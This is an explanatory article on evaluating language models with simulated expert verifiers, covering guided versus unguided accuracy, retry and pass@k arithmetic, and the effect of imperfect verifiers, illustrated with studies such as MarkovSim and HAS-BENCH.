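# Human-in-the-loop proxy evaluation: testing language models with simulated expert verification

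## What is a human-in-the-loop proxy evaluation?

A human-in-the-loop proxy evaluation tests a language model using a stand-in for a human expert. The stand-in can be a stored answer key, a program, or a second language model. It checks the model's work during the task, and the result changes what the model produces next. Engineers call a system "human in the loop" when a person checks or steers an automated process while it runs. The proxy version estimates how well a model would do when working with a knowledgeable person, without hiring one.

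DevAI, for example, is a benchmark (a fixed collection of test tasks) with 55 programming tasks in machine learning and data science, each split into requirements that depend on one another. One task calls for the Electronics part of a public collection of Amazon reviews. OpenAI's model o3-mini wrote a program that read a local file instead, or fell back on dummy data. An ordinary test would score that program, and the model would fail the data-loading requirement and those that depend on it. In *Interactive Evaluation of Large Language Models for Multi-Requirement Software Engineering Tasks*, Rontogiannis, Peyrard and colleagues gave o3-mini feedback and another try. A second model, the "interviewer", which had a reference solution, pointed out the missing step and named the library, dataset and configuration to use.

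Scoring the first version of the program is an unguided evaluation, in which the model produces its answer with no outside checking or correction before scoring. Scoring the revised version is a guided evaluation, in which verification during the task changes what the model generates next or which output the tester keeps. An evaluation can therefore be guided even if the model receives no feedback, as when it writes ten programs and a checker picks out the one that works. Rontogiannis and colleagues score both versions by the share of requirements the program meets, counting a requirement only if the program also meets its prerequisites. The guided gain is guided accuracy minus unguided accuracy on the same tasks.

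### The parts of a guided test

Two guided tests of one model on the same tasks can give quite different scores, depending on several choices the tester makes about the expert.

One difference among these evaluations is who or what stands in for the human. *ST-WebAgentBench* (2024), a benchmark for the safety of agents that operate websites, uses about the simplest stand-in. The agent can call a tool to ask the user for permission, and a simulated user automatically confirms. This can show whether an agent asks before it acts, but not how it responds to a refusal, because the simulated user never refuses. A program can do more than confirm when a rule determines the answer to every question. *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* (2026) tests how well models gather missing information, and in three of its settings an algorithm computes the replies, so they are correct by construction. In its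 game of twenty questions, and in a clinical setting where the tested model asks for findings in free text, a language model has to interpret the questions. Its replies can vary with sampling and wording, so the stand-in also needed testing, and a graduate-level annotator independently labelled 300 of the twenty-questions items to check it.

What the expert knows probably matters more. The interviewer in the DevAI tests reads the reference solution, the requirements, the model's program and any errors from running it. Few human reviewers have a reference solution, since someone who already had a working solution would have little reason to ask a model for one. Other simulated experts see only the task and the model's work, and have to rely on their own competence to judge it.

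The expert can check every step, every full draft, or only the end product. *AutoResearchClaw* (2026), a system that automates research from the literature search to the written paper, has seven modes, which range from no human input, through three fixed checkpoints or six high-leverage decision points, to explicit approval at every stage. The timing of the checks matters because an early mistake carries into later steps. *SciCode* (2024), a benchmark of research programming, splits each main problem into subproblems that build on one another. The tester can let the model continue from its own earlier solutions or replace them with the reference ones. Replacing them amounts to having an expert silently repair every step before the next one begins, so each subproblem is tested on its own. If the model continues from its own solutions, errors accumulate, which makes the test harder and also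 closer to how scientists would use the model.

The stand-in's feedback can range from a single bit to the full answer. The stand-in can give only a verdict, which is whether the output is right or wrong. It can also locate the error, hint at a remedy, or give a correction, meaning the right content for all or part of the output. The boundaries between these kinds of feedback are not sharp. In *VLM Agents Generate Their Own Memories* (2024), a household simulator's message "The Toaster is full right now" explains why an action failed, while "The Pillow needs to be put onto a Sofa" nearly gives the next action. The DevAI "hint" about the Amazon reviews was a correction, at least for that one requirement, because it contained the exact dataset name that the model had lacked. Rontogiannis and colleagues acknowledge that overly specific hints may reveal the solution and that vague ones may do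 nothing.

Finally, the loop needs a stopping rule. In the DevAI tests, it ends when the interviewer judges that the program meets all requirements, or after a maximum number of rounds. If the interviewer approves a program by mistake, the search for errors ends while one is still there.

### MarkovSim: a proxy engineer at work

Lei, Chen and Zhang (2026), in *MarkovSim*, used a stand-in that did not have the answers. MarkovSim is an agent system for finite element analysis, the standard way to compute how a structure responds to loads, heat or vibration by dividing it into many small pieces. In this system, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 operates the engineering software Abaqus. The model first writes a specification of the problem and then a plan, and then it builds the simulation step by step.

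An engineer must confirm the specification and approve the plan. A request to simulate "a cube under uniaxial compression", for example, leaves out the cube's size, material and load, so the agent has to ask for them. While building, the agent consults the engineer when it is uncertain, when a decision is consequential, or when a step still fails after a fixed number of attempts. Any correction becomes part of the specification for that step.

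In the experiments, another model, Claude Opus 4.8, played the engineer. Lei and colleagues chose a stronger model than the one under test so that weak reviewing would not limit the results. At each checkpoint, the proxy could inspect what a human engineer would see: the problem statement, the model database and result files, rendered views of the structure, and the scripts. It replied with either an approval or a correction of the engineering intent. It never saw the reference values or the agent's own notes on what had gone wrong. A fresh copy handled each checkpoint, with no memory of earlier ones.

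The proxy engineer did not have the reference solution. A supervising agent, also running on Claude Opus 4.8, verified each of the proxy's decisions before passing it on, and ruled on matters outside engineering review, such as whether to allow more attempts. The same agent graded the finished runs against the published reference. Lei and colleagues do not report whether it could see the reference values during a run. If it could, its checks might have brought some of that information into the run. Lei and colleagues preferred a proxy partly because a human expert might remember the published answers, but Claude Opus 4.8 may also have seen some of them in its training data, since three of the six problems come from a benchmark collection printed in 1986.

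The system attempted each of the six problems three times, and a run passed if its result fell within 10 percent of the reference. Sixteen of the 18 runs passed. The proxy reviewed the work at 134 checkpoints, about seven per run. It approved the work at 79.9 percent of them and made 27 corrections. All the corrections concerned engineering intent, such as the direction of a load or the shape that a drawing implied, rather than the operation of the software.

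Two runs failed. In one, the agent used mismatched units in two steps. The error surfaced only when the agent tried to extract the result, and its attempted repair damaged the model so badly that the run ended with no answer. In the other, the agent reported a stress with the right magnitude but the wrong sign. Neither the agent's own checks nor the proxy expert's review caught the error, so the run ended with a wrong answer.

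Lei and colleagues ran no unguided comparison, so their guided accuracy of 16 out of 18 doesn't show how much the proxy helped. The corrections give a rough idea. A tapered beam under its own weight passed three times without any corrections, so the system would presumably have managed it alone. The buckling of an L-shaped bracket also passed three times, but the proxy made three or four corrections in every run, and some of those runs might well have failed without them. The limitations Lei and colleagues list include the missing baselines and the need to validate the collaboration with practising engineers.

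### Where the method comes from

Researchers in machine translation were simulating expert users by 2000. In interactive machine translation, a translator and a program write a translation together. TransType, a system from the Université de Montréal, suggested how to continue the text after each character the translator typed. In *TransType*, Langlais, Foster and Lapalme (2000) measured its value by simulating a user who reads every suggestion and accepts it as soon as it is correct. In their worked example, this user needed 43 keystrokes to enter a French sentence of 106 characters when the program completed single words, and 26 when it could complete longer units. In their wider evaluation, the simulated user typed less than a third of the characters. *User Interface Aspects of a Translation Typing System* (Sauvé, Langlais and Lapalme, 2001) reports that ten real translators produced text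 35 percent more slowly with the tool on average, though almost all of them believed it had sped them up.

The successor project, TransType2, replaced the imaginary user with a mechanical procedure. *Statistical Approaches to Computer-Assisted Translation* (Barrachina, Bender and colleagues, 2009) treats a finished reference translation as the text the user has in mind. The procedure compares the program's proposal with the reference from the left and corrects the first character that differs. The program then writes a new ending that fits everything up to that point, and the cycle repeats until the whole sentence matches. Each replaced character counts as a keystroke and each jump to the next error as a mouse action, with one more action to accept the final sentence. Effort is the total number of actions divided by the number of characters in the reference. For English-to-Spanish printer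 manuals, the best system needed 16.7 actions per 100 characters.

Barrachina and colleagues rightly did not report accuracy for these interactive runs. If the stand-in expert supplies the right content and the loop continues until the output matches the answer key, the final accuracy is 100 percent regardless of the program, so only the effort is informative. An accuracy score from a guided run is informative only if the test limits the help, either by capping the number of rounds or by withholding part of the answer.

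The procedure's inventors designed it for statistical systems, but researchers have continued to use it with newer ones. *NMT-Keras* (2018) applied it to neural translation and reduced the effort for English-to-German texts from the European Union from 30.5 to 19.8 actions per 100 characters. *Segment-Based Interactive Machine Translation for Pre-trained Models* (2024) still simulates its user and counts typed words, keystrokes and mouse actions.

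In *IMTLab*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) programmed simulated users to correct translations in five ways, from repairing the first draft in one go to working outwards from a randomly chosen correct word. If the system ignores too many corrections, or the exchange takes too many rounds, the simulated user stops interacting and edits the rest directly. The choice of correction method made a large difference. With one of the English-to-German systems and the same answer key, repairing the first draft without further interaction took about 86 keystrokes per sentence. Correcting errors from left to right, with a new proposal after each correction, took about 66, while starting from a random word took about 104.

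Huang and colleagues call the reference translation an oracle, meaning a perfect verifier that accepts every correct output and rejects every wrong one. That term is accurate only if the reference is the sole correct answer. But most sentences have several good translations, and this user rejects all but one.

People can do this kind of stepwise correction too. For *ToolComp*, Nath, Raja and colleagues (2025) collected 485 questions that a model can answer only by chaining several tools, such as a web search followed by a calculation. A language model proposed a plan, then proposed steps one at a time. Human annotators marked each part of a step (the reasoning, the choice of tool, and the input to the tool) as correct or incorrect and rewrote whatever was wrong. The model then continued from the corrected step, until an annotator agreed that the task was finished. This is a guided run, but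 Nath and colleagues used it to build the benchmark, not to score the model. The runs yielded 1,731 step-level labels and a verified answer to each question. They then ranked models that worked without human correction, and the best, OpenAI's o1-preview, answered 61.8 percent of the questions correctly.

### Why researchers use stand-ins

The ToolComp annotators' work can be reused as an answer key but not as guidance, because the next model will make different mistakes at different steps. A guided test with real experts needs their time again for every model and every repetition. *NMT-Keras* gives the "prohibitive cost" of experiments with real users as the reason for simulating them, and Huang and colleagues likewise value being able to analyse a system quickly and at no real-world cost. For MarkovSim, 18 runs of a single system already required 134 reviews.

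Human experts also make it difficult to repeat a test. An engineer who has reviewed one attempt at a problem remembers it during the next, so three runs with the same engineer are not three independent measurements. Lei and colleagues could start each review with a proxy that had no memory of earlier attempts. In specialised fields, experts may also not be available. Lei and colleagues describe expert time and attention as a central bottleneck in simulation-driven research, which is why people want to automate the work.

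The simulated expert may still behave differently from a real person. *Judgment-Grounded Expansion for Peer Review Generation* (2026) uses simulated human input to steer a model that drafts peer reviews. It compares that input with material from real users and describes it as a reasonable approximation, but acknowledges that such checks cannot validate it directly. In *TellOnce* (2026), a study of corrections to coding agents, a simulated user matched five AI researchers well on when to step in but less well on what to correct.

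### Other things that go by the same name

No paper seems to have defined the phrase "human-in-the-loop proxy". Lei and colleagues write "the proxy", and translation researchers speak of simulated users. The broader term "human-in-the-loop" is no more precise. *VLM Agents Generate Their Own Memories* has a "human-in-the-loop phase" in which the simulator's messages take the place of a human in one experiment and actual people correct the model in another.

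In evaluation, "human in the loop" also often refers to experts who check the benchmark itself. Nath and colleagues had people inspect every ToolComp example by hand, then recheck the questions on which four strong models all disagreed with the answer key. This work happens before anyone scores a model, so it does not guide the model. But a guided test still depends on it, because a simulated expert with a wrong key will steer a model away from right answers. *SciCode-Verified* (2026) repairs SciCode, a benchmark in which a single bad reference value can make a model fail an entire problem. With the repaired data, the scores of twelve leading models on the main problems rose by 53 to 70 percentage points. One problem had to be removed because its specification did not determine a unique answer and no method could reproduce the one in the key.

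The term "human-in-the-loop" also covers experts who grade finished outputs. In the survey behind *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025), 74 percent of respondents relied on human-in-the-loop evaluation, meaning that domain experts, operators or end users validate what the agent has produced. If the grade comes after the work and changes nothing in it, the evaluation is unguided, even when the grader is an expert. Some of the teams interviewed for the same study have agents that recommend an action, and an engineer decides whether to carry it out. The engineer's verdict then determines what happens next, and a proxy evaluation is meant to reproduce this situation without the engineer.

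## What does a guided accuracy score measure?

An engineer who gets a wrong answer from a model can reject it and ask for another, choose among several answers, or repair the faulty part. The same model scores differently under each form of guidance. If a model solves 30 percent of its tasks unguided, its probability of a correct output, p, is 0.3. With a perfect verifier, it scores 51 percent with two tries and 83 percent with five. If the engineer rewrites every wrong step instead, it scores 100 percent. A guided accuracy score is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which form of guidance was used, but simple probability shows how much each form contributes.

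### Retrying until a perfect verifier accepts

In the simplest loop, the expert gives only verdicts. The model submits an output, a perfect verifier accepts or rejects it, and the model has up to k tries. It fails the task only if every try fails. If the tries are independent, that happens with probability (1 − p)^k, so guided accuracy is

1 − (1 − p)^k

If each try has a 30 percent chance of success (p = 0.3) and the model gets five tries (k = 5), the probability that all five fail is 0.7^5, or about 17 percent, so guided accuracy is about 83 percent. The guided gain is 53 percentage points, but the model is no better at the task, because each try still succeeds 30 percent of the time and the verifier rejects the failures.

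This calculation assumes that all tasks are equally hard. Suppose instead that the model solves half the tasks 60 percent of the time and never solves the other half. Its unguided accuracy is still 30 percent. With five tries, it solves 99 percent of the easier half and none of the rest, so its guided accuracy is just under 50 percent.

The difference arises because the curve is concave, meaning that it flattens out as p rises. Raising p from 0 to 0.3 adds 83 percentage points to five-try accuracy, while raising it from 0.3 to 0.6 adds only 16. When some tasks have success rates above the average and others are equally far below it, the low rates reduce accuracy more than the high rates raise it. Putting a benchmark's average success rate into the formula therefore gives too high a figure unless all the tasks are equally hard. *More Bang for the Buck* (2026), a study of how to spend a fixed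 budget of tries, avoids this mistake by giving each task its own success rate, computing (1 − p)^k for each, and subtracting the average from 1.

The error can be large in practice. *FinancialAuditBench* (Huang, Babu and colleagues, 2026) ran eleven models eight times on each of 45 auditing tasks. In each task, the model fills in a spreadsheet from a client's documents and passes only if it meets every applicable criterion. Claude Opus 5.5 passed 69 percent of its runs. If all the tasks had been equally hard, it would have passed at least once in five tries on 99.7 percent of them. It actually did so on 85 percent, and on 87 percent with eight tries. It passed all eight runs on 20 tasks (44 percent), where equal difficulty would predict about 5 percent. It failed all eight on six tasks and had mixed results on the other 19, which are the only ones where retrying can help.

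How fast the remaining failures disappear depends on how many tasks have success rates close to zero. If the success rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average of the formula is k/(k + 1), which is 83 percent for five tries, 91 percent for ten and 99 percent for a hundred. Halving the failures then takes about twice as many tries, whereas a single extra try would halve them if every task had p = 0.5. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) proves more generally that the negative logarithm of average success shrinks as a power of k if and only if the distribution of success rates follows a power law near zero.

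*Large Language Monkeys* (2024) drew 10,000 samples for each of a set of mathematics problems and found that the model could solve many of them but rarely did. A program can reject thousands of wrong answers to find a correct one, but no engineer would do this. A guided score that relies on very many tries is therefore a poor estimate of what a person and a model could do together.

### What a guesser would score

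A perfect verifier also helps someone who knows nothing about the subject. On a question with four options, a guesser who never repeats a rejected answer is right 25 percent of the time on the first try, 50 percent within two tries, 75 percent within three and 100 percent within four. On a true-or-false question, the same guesser is always right within two tries.

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, used this fact to re-examine reports that models could correct their own reasoning. In the reported experiments, a model reviewed and revised its answer, and the revisions stopped as soon as the answer matched the answer key. On five-option questions about everyday knowledge, two rounds of revision raised GPT-3.5's accuracy from 75.8 to 89.7 percent.

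The comparison replaced the model's revisions with random guesses among the remaining options. If accuracy before round j is x, guessing adds (1 − x)/(5 − j), which is a quarter of the remaining failures in the first round and a third in the second. GPT-3.5 gained 13.9 points with guidance, only 1.8 more than guessing from the same first answers, which reached 87.9 percent. GPT-4 rose from 82.0 to 85.5 percent, below the 91.0 percent that guessing would have reached, presumably because it often kept or repeated answers that the key had already ruled out.

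The answer key also kept correct answers from being revised. When Huang, Chen and colleagues removed it and had GPT-3.5 revise every answer twice, accuracy fell to 41.8 percent because the model often replaced correct answers with wrong ones. When the key stops the loop at a correct answer, accuracy cannot fall between rounds, however bad the revisions are. A positive guided gain is therefore weak evidence that a model can use feedback, and the tester should compare it with a guesser's gain in the same loop.

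Guessing matters less when the answer is a number or a program, but several tries can still make it a problem. *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (2026) includes a scoring guide in which a benchmark is moderately vulnerable if uninformed guessing passes at least 10 percent of the time. Over five independent guesses, a 10 percent chance of passing becomes 41 percent. Keeping the total below 10 percent requires a chance of about 2 percent or less on each guess. A benchmark that is safe for unguided evaluation may therefore need harder questions or fewer tries in a guided one.

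### Choosing among several outputs

The expert can also ask for k outputs at once and choose the best. An expert who always recognises a correct output will succeed whenever at least one of the k is correct. The probability of this is pass@k. For independent outputs it equals 1 − (1 − p)^k, the same as for retrying up to k times, but retrying takes fewer outputs on average. With p = 0.3, retrying up to five times takes 2.8 tries on average, while choosing among five outputs requires all five.

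Testers usually estimate pass@k by generating more than k outputs for each task. If c of n outputs are correct, the estimate is

1 − C(n − c, k)/C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. The fraction is the share of possible selections that contain no correct output. *Get Hint-Augmented GRPO Done Right Through Activation Steering* (2026), which credits the metric to Chen and colleagues (2021), uses this estimator with eight outputs per question. If two of the eight are correct and k is 5, then 6 of the 56 possible selections miss both, so the estimate is 89 percent. It is tempting to take the observed success rate of 25 percent and put it into the retry formula, but that would give 76 percent. This shortcut is too low on average, again because the curve is concave. Chance makes the observed rates more spread out than the true ones, and the curve penalises spread.

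A model can have a high pass@k and still be very unreliable. *Bank-World* (2026), a benchmark of banking workflows, also reports pass^k, the probability that all k tries succeed. In one of its settings, a Gemini model from Google solved 19 of 25 tasks at least once in eight tries (a pass@8 of 76 percent), and OpenAI's Sol solved 20 (80 percent). But Sol solved eight tasks in all eight tries (a pass^8 of 32 percent), and the Gemini model solved none in all eight (0 percent). The two models are almost equally useful to an expert who checks everything and never errs, but the difference in reliability would matter a great deal to a bank that checked only some of the work.

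Pass@k also leaves out mistakes in choosing an output. *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues, 2026) defines the generation-verification gap as pass@k minus the success rate of the method that picks the output. With a perfect verifier, the gap is zero. If the method picks at random, its success rate equals the unguided accuracy, so with p = 0.3 and five outputs the gap is 53 points. Real verifiers usually fall between these extremes. Saad-Falcon and colleagues used 33 language models as judges or answer scorers and found that success rates varied by up to 37.5 points depending on which model chose. So when a language model plays the expert, the guided score depends on that model as well as the model under test. Reporting pass@k beside the guided score shows how often the model under test produced a correct output that the stand-in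 expert failed to pick.

Some testers also use the answer key to choose the procedure's settings. In *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, Bahuguna (2026) calculated a ceiling of this kind for self-consistency, a method in which a model answers a question many times and the most common answer is chosen. Two small models answered 198 graduate-level science questions, at least 64 times each. For one model, Qwen2.5-7B, voting over 64 answers raised average accuracy from 34.2 to 36.9 percent but reduced it on 56.6 percent of the questions. Bahuguna therefore used the answer key to pick the best number of votes for each question, from 1 to 64. This raised accuracy to 48.6 percent, 14 points above a single answer. For the other model, Llama-3-8B, the improvement was 17 points.

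These ceilings are too high, because Bahuguna used the same samples to choose the number of votes and to score that choice. Some settings look best only by luck, which inflates the score. Similarly, if you flip two fair coins and keep the better result, you get heads 75 percent of the time, even though each coin lands heads only half the time. When Bahuguna chose the settings on half of the samples and scored them on the other half, the ceilings fell by more than two points, and a further check suggested that the overstatement was four to five points. The likely headroom is 10 to 12 points for Qwen and 11 to 14 for Llama, and reaching even that would require knowing the answers. A simple rule that voted only when a few initial answers disagreed scored 36.8 percent with Qwen, about the same as always voting.

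The same bias can affect a guided evaluation. If the tester tries different numbers of rounds or wordings of a hint, and reports only the setting that scores highest against the answer key, the result is partly luck. Fresh runs with the chosen setting would remove this error.

### Correcting one step at a time

Many tasks consist of steps that build on one another, and an expert can correct each step before the model continues. Suppose a task has ten steps, one wrong step ruins the result, and the model gets each step right 90 percent of the time when all earlier steps are correct. This 90 percent is the conditional step accuracy. Without guidance, the model completes the whole task correctly with probability 0.9^10, or about 35 percent.

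If the expert repairs every wrong step, the success rate is always 100 percent, so only the expert's effort is informative, as in the translation experiments. Here the conditional step accuracy is 90 percent and the expert makes one correction per task on average. A model with a conditional step accuracy of 50 percent would need five corrections per task for the same score.

Real reviewers miss some errors. If the expert misses 30 percent of them, each step ends up correct with probability 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.7 = 0.97, and a ten-step task succeeds with probability 0.97^10, or 74 percent. With the same model and expert, a 50-step task succeeds only 22 percent of the time, and the expert could miss no more than about 6 percent of the errors if success were to return to 74 percent. An expert can also introduce errors. If the expert who misses 30 percent of errors also makes 2 percent of the correct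 steps wrong, success on the ten-step task drops from 74 to 61 percent.

The engineering simulations by Lei and colleagues show how well such a model fits real work. The proxy engineer saw only the points at which the agent asked for review, and its approval does not guarantee that the work was right, so its approval rate of about 80 percent should not be read as the conditional step accuracy. Corrections averaged 1.5 per run, but the number differed widely between the L-shaped bracket and the tapered beam.

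Eight faults in these runs passed the checks on their own step and became part of the model of the structure. Two of them came from steps that were each correct but conflicted with each other, which no check of a single step could have revealed. An expert who approves only correct steps can therefore still end up with a wrong result, unless the answer key specifies how the steps fit together. However, the agent later repaired seven of the eight faults. The calculation above treats every missed error as fatal, which is too pessimistic for a system that can correct its earlier work.

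### When the verifier makes mistakes

An imperfect verifier rejects some correct outputs and accepts some wrong ones. Let s be the share of correct outputs that it accepts, and f the false acceptance rate, the share of wrong outputs that it accepts. On any one try, the model produces a correct output that the verifier accepts with probability ps, and a wrong one that it accepts with probability (1 − p)f. The accuracy of the accepted outputs is therefore

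ps / (ps + (1 − p)f)

With p = 0.3, s = 0.95 and f = 0.2, this is 0.285 / (0.285 + 0.14), or 67 percent. A third of the outputs the verifier accepts are wrong, even though it catches four out of five wrong outputs, because the model produces more than twice as many wrong outputs as correct ones.

More tries don't change the 67 percent, at least if all the tasks are equally hard. They only reduce the number of tasks without an accepted output. The verifier rejects a given output with probability 0.575, so it rejects five in a row with probability 0.575^5, or 6 percent. In the other 94 percent of tasks, the accepted output is correct 67 percent of the time.

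| Tries allowed | Correct and accepted | Wrong but accepted | Unresolved | Correct with a perfect verifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 28.5% | 14.0% | 57.5% | 30.0% |
| 2 | 44.9% | 22.0% | 33.1% | 51.0% |
| 5 | 62.8% | 30.9% | 6.3% | 83.2% |
| 10 | 66.8% | 32.8% | 0.4% | 97.2% |

A tester who counted every accepted output as a success would report a 94 percent success rate after five tries, when the true rate is 63 percent. This overestimate occurs whenever the same imperfect verifier both guides the model and grades it.

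Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, measured the problem on two collections of short programming tasks. They used the original, fairly limited tests as the verifier and a much larger set of tests to decide which programs were correct. A larger share of the accepted programs was wrong when the model was weaker. This follows from the formula even when the verifier's error rates are fixed. With s = 0.95 and f = 0.2, accepted outputs are 92 percent correct for a model with p = 0.7 but only 35 percent correct for one with p = 0.1. Stroebl and colleagues conclude that no number of retries lets a weak model catch up with a sufficiently strong one, meaning one whose first answer is right more often than the weak model's accepted answers.

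Accepting wrong outputs is worse than rejecting correct ones, as long as extra tries take little time or compute. If f is zero, every accepted output is correct, and a low s only makes the loop slower. The verifier helps only if s is larger than f. Otherwise, the accepted outputs are no more accurate than the model's unfiltered ones. *More Bang for the Buck* gives the same condition for its retry scheme, which it extends to verifiers that make mistakes.

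Differences in difficulty make this worse, because the tasks that need many tries are mostly the hard ones. Stroebl and colleagues model the effect with values observed for Llama 3.1 8B. On each try, Llama solves 58 percent of the tasks with probability 0.87 and the rest with probability 0.13, and the tests accept every correct program and a quarter of the wrong ones. A program accepted on the first try is correct 84 percent of the time. Most of the easy tasks are then finished, and they make up only 17 percent of the tasks that get a second try. A program accepted on the second try is correct 58 percent of the time, and one accepted on the third only 42 percent. If a wrong program does as much harm as a correct one does good, a third try is not worth making. In their experiments with real programs, which weighted the harm of a wrong program at four times the benefit of a correct one, the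 best number of tries was five or fewer for all four models.

The natural remedy is a second check, and Xu, Quan and Freitas (2026), in *Reasoning without Gold Standards*, give bounds on how much it can help. They study programs that translate an informal argument into a formal language. A proof checker can test whether the formal version is valid, but not whether it means the same as the original, so language models have to judge the meaning. Xu and colleagues define the pass-but-wrong rate as the share of tasks on which the loop returns a wrong output that passes every check. In the worked example with five tries, this rate is 31 percent.

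Before a new check is added, the pass-but-wrong rate is w and the share of tasks that end correctly is c. The new check would accept a share a of the wrong outputs the loop has been returning and reject a share r of the correct ones. The theorem puts the new pass-but-wrong rate between aw and w + rc. The rate can't fall below aw because wrong outputs that pass the new check are still returned. It can rise by as much as rc because the check can reject a correct output, and the loop then continues and may return a wrong one.

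Suppose the added check has the same error rates as the original, a = 0.2 and r = 0.05. The theorem then bounds the pass-but-wrong rate between 6 and 34 percent. If the two checks make mistakes independently, the rate is 8 percent, with 75 percent of the tasks ending correctly and 17 percent staying unresolved, a clear improvement on the single check. The theorem assumes that both loops receive the same sequence of outputs, but not that the checks are independent. When the checks also give feedback, a new check changes what the model writes next, and the bounds no longer apply.

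Xu and colleagues measured the pass-but-wrong rate, the share of all outputs that passed every check but that a separate language model judged wrong. The rate was 9.0 percent on ProofNet, a collection of undergraduate mathematics, and 10.7 percent on e-SNLI, a collection of everyday inferences with explanations. Because 81.0 percent of the mathematics outputs passed every check, compared with 50.3 percent of the everyday inferences, about one in nine accepted outputs was wrong in mathematics and about one in five in everyday reasoning. When the researchers removed the judge that compares each formal statement with its source, the pass-but-wrong rates rose to 15.2 and 28.0 percent.

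### When the tries and checks are not independent

Most of the formulas above assume that tries at the same task are independent and have the same chance of success. *Bank-World* states this condition for its own repeated-run figures, and also requires the system's configuration to stay fixed. Expert feedback breaks the condition because it is meant to make the next try better. If the feedback works, guided accuracy will be higher than pass@k for the same number of tries. Pass@k is a harder baseline to beat than unguided accuracy because it already includes the benefit of having several chances.

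A model may also respond to feedback by repeating an earlier output. In the e-SNLI experiments by Xu and colleagues, 99.1 percent of first revisions differed from all earlier versions, but only 39.2 percent of second revisions did. A consistent verifier will reject a repeated output again. If two of five tries are repeats, the model has only three distinct tries, and with p = 0.3 its expected score is 66 percent instead of 83 percent.

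A model can also make the same mistake on every try. *CliniCARE-Bench* (2026), which tests reasoning about patient records, separates this from ordinary variability by reporting how often all tries agree and how often the shared answer is wrong. Retrying doesn't fix these mistakes, and a human reviewer may take the agreement as a sign that the answer is right.

The verifier's mistakes tend to repeat as well. Stroebl and colleagues examined a programming task that asks for the positive numbers in a list. A model wrote a program that also cut off everything after the decimal point. The original tests contained only whole numbers, so they accepted the program and would do so every time. A human or language model verifier, by contrast, might judge the same output differently on different occasions. If such a verifier accepts a wrong output 20 percent of the time, and each judgement is independent,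 a model that submits it five times has a 67 percent chance of getting it accepted.

Two checks catch far fewer errors together if they tend to miss the same ones. If each check accepts 20 percent of wrong outputs, 4 percent will pass both when the checks are independent, but 20 percent will when they always make the same mistakes. Xu and colleagues found that their judge of whether the formal version covers everything in the source missed 92 percent of the unfaithful outputs that their statement-level judge had missed.

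A tester also can't safely use a false acceptance rate measured on another set of tasks. The statement-level judge accepted 9.8 percent of the statements that human annotators marked wrong in miniF2F, a collection of mathematics problems, and 73.3 percent in ProofNet. For a model with p = 0.3 and a verifier that accepts 95 percent of correct outputs, the accuracy of accepted work would be 81 percent at the lower false acceptance rate and 36 percent at the higher one.

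## How much does correct guidance raise accuracy?

Formulas can predict how much a perfect verifier adds to a model's score. But a person working with a model also answers questions and comments on drafts, and measuring how much that adds requires giving the model the same tasks with and without help. *HAS-BENCH* (Wu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) made this comparison on 397 tasks with five models.

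### The same tasks with and without a simulated person

The tasks cover six domains: customer service for a retailer (94 tasks), a telephone company (100) and an airline (31), plus programming (115), research planning (30) and bargaining (27). OpenAI's GPT-4.1 simulates the human in the main experiments. It also grades whatever a program can't check, such as whether a research plan is specific enough. A run counts as a success only if it meets every criterion for the task.

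Wu and colleagues tested three levels of a five-level scale of human involvement (A1 to A5). At A1 (full automation), the agent cannot contact anyone. At A3 (equal partnership), it can ask the simulated person for missing information, comments on a draft, or approval of an action, and the person mostly waits to be asked. At A4 (agent-assisted), the person also volunteers one prepared piece of information at a fixed point in the run.

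Equal partnership beat full automation by 8.4 percentage points on average. This average weights each domain equally, so the 30 research tasks count as much as the 115 programming tasks. Weighting every task equally gives 8.6 points. The gain varied widely by model. GPT-4.1 gained 16.9 points, GPT-4.1-mini 13.7, Claude Sonnet 4 about 9 and DeepSeek-V3 about 2.5, while Llama-3.1-8B, the smallest model, lost 0.2 points.

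These figures are net of tasks that models solved alone but failed with guidance. Wu and colleagues report a rescue rate, the share of a model's unguided failures that it solves with the person's help. The numbers of tasks gained and lost can be calculated from this rate and the success rates. GPT-4.1 solved 90 tasks alone and 141 with help, gaining 73 and losing 22. In programming, GPT-4.1-mini gained 29 tasks and lost 20, nearly half of the 42 it had solved alone.

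Some of these changes in results are probably due to chance. Each model attempted each task only once per setting, so nobody knows how many results would have changed in a second unguided run. The rescue rate is especially hard to interpret because a second try without guidance would also rescue some failures. The net gain is more reliable because chance also turns some successes into failures.

Guidance also made the agents safer by one measure. On 35 tasks that involve a protected action, such as changing a booking, the share of runs without an unapproved action rose by an average of 26.9 percentage points. But a fully automated agent can't ask for approval, so it can pass this test only by not taking the protected action. Giving the agent someone to ask was therefore likely to improve the result.

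### Missing facts or better checking?

In one airline task, a customer wants to move a booking to the cheapest flights on the following day. The customer wants economy, but the request doesn't mention the cabin. Working alone, the agent kept the original business cabin and failed. With the simulated customer available, it asked about the cabin and the flights, got approval for the change, and passed.

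The agent here lacked a fact that it could not have worked out on its own, so the customer was not correcting a mistake in its work. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the user holds key information about the problem in all three customer-service domains, and that bargaining is not a well-defined task without someone to bargain with. The gain from guidance in these four domains therefore comes partly from supplying missing facts and partly from verification.

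Programming and research tasks allow a cleaner comparison because the agent has the specification or research goal from the start and can make a meaningful attempt alone. The table shows the share of tasks solved.

| Model | Programming, alone | Programming, with help | Research, alone | Research, with help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 39.1% | 52.2% | 13.3% | 66.7% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 36.5% | 44.3% | 6.7% | 40.0% |
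| Claude Sonnet 4 | 26.1% | 52.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 20.0% | 28.7% | 20.0% | 20.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.7% | 1.7% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Across all five models, help raised the success rate in programming and research by 12.4 points, from 21.2 to 33.7 percent. In the other four domains it rose by only 6.4 points, although the simulated person had information there that the agent needed. So supplying missing facts is unlikely to explain all of the gains. It may still explain some of them, even in programming and research, because every scenario specifies what the simulated person knows and what the agent can't see, and in some, the hidden part is a requirement that the finished work has to meet.

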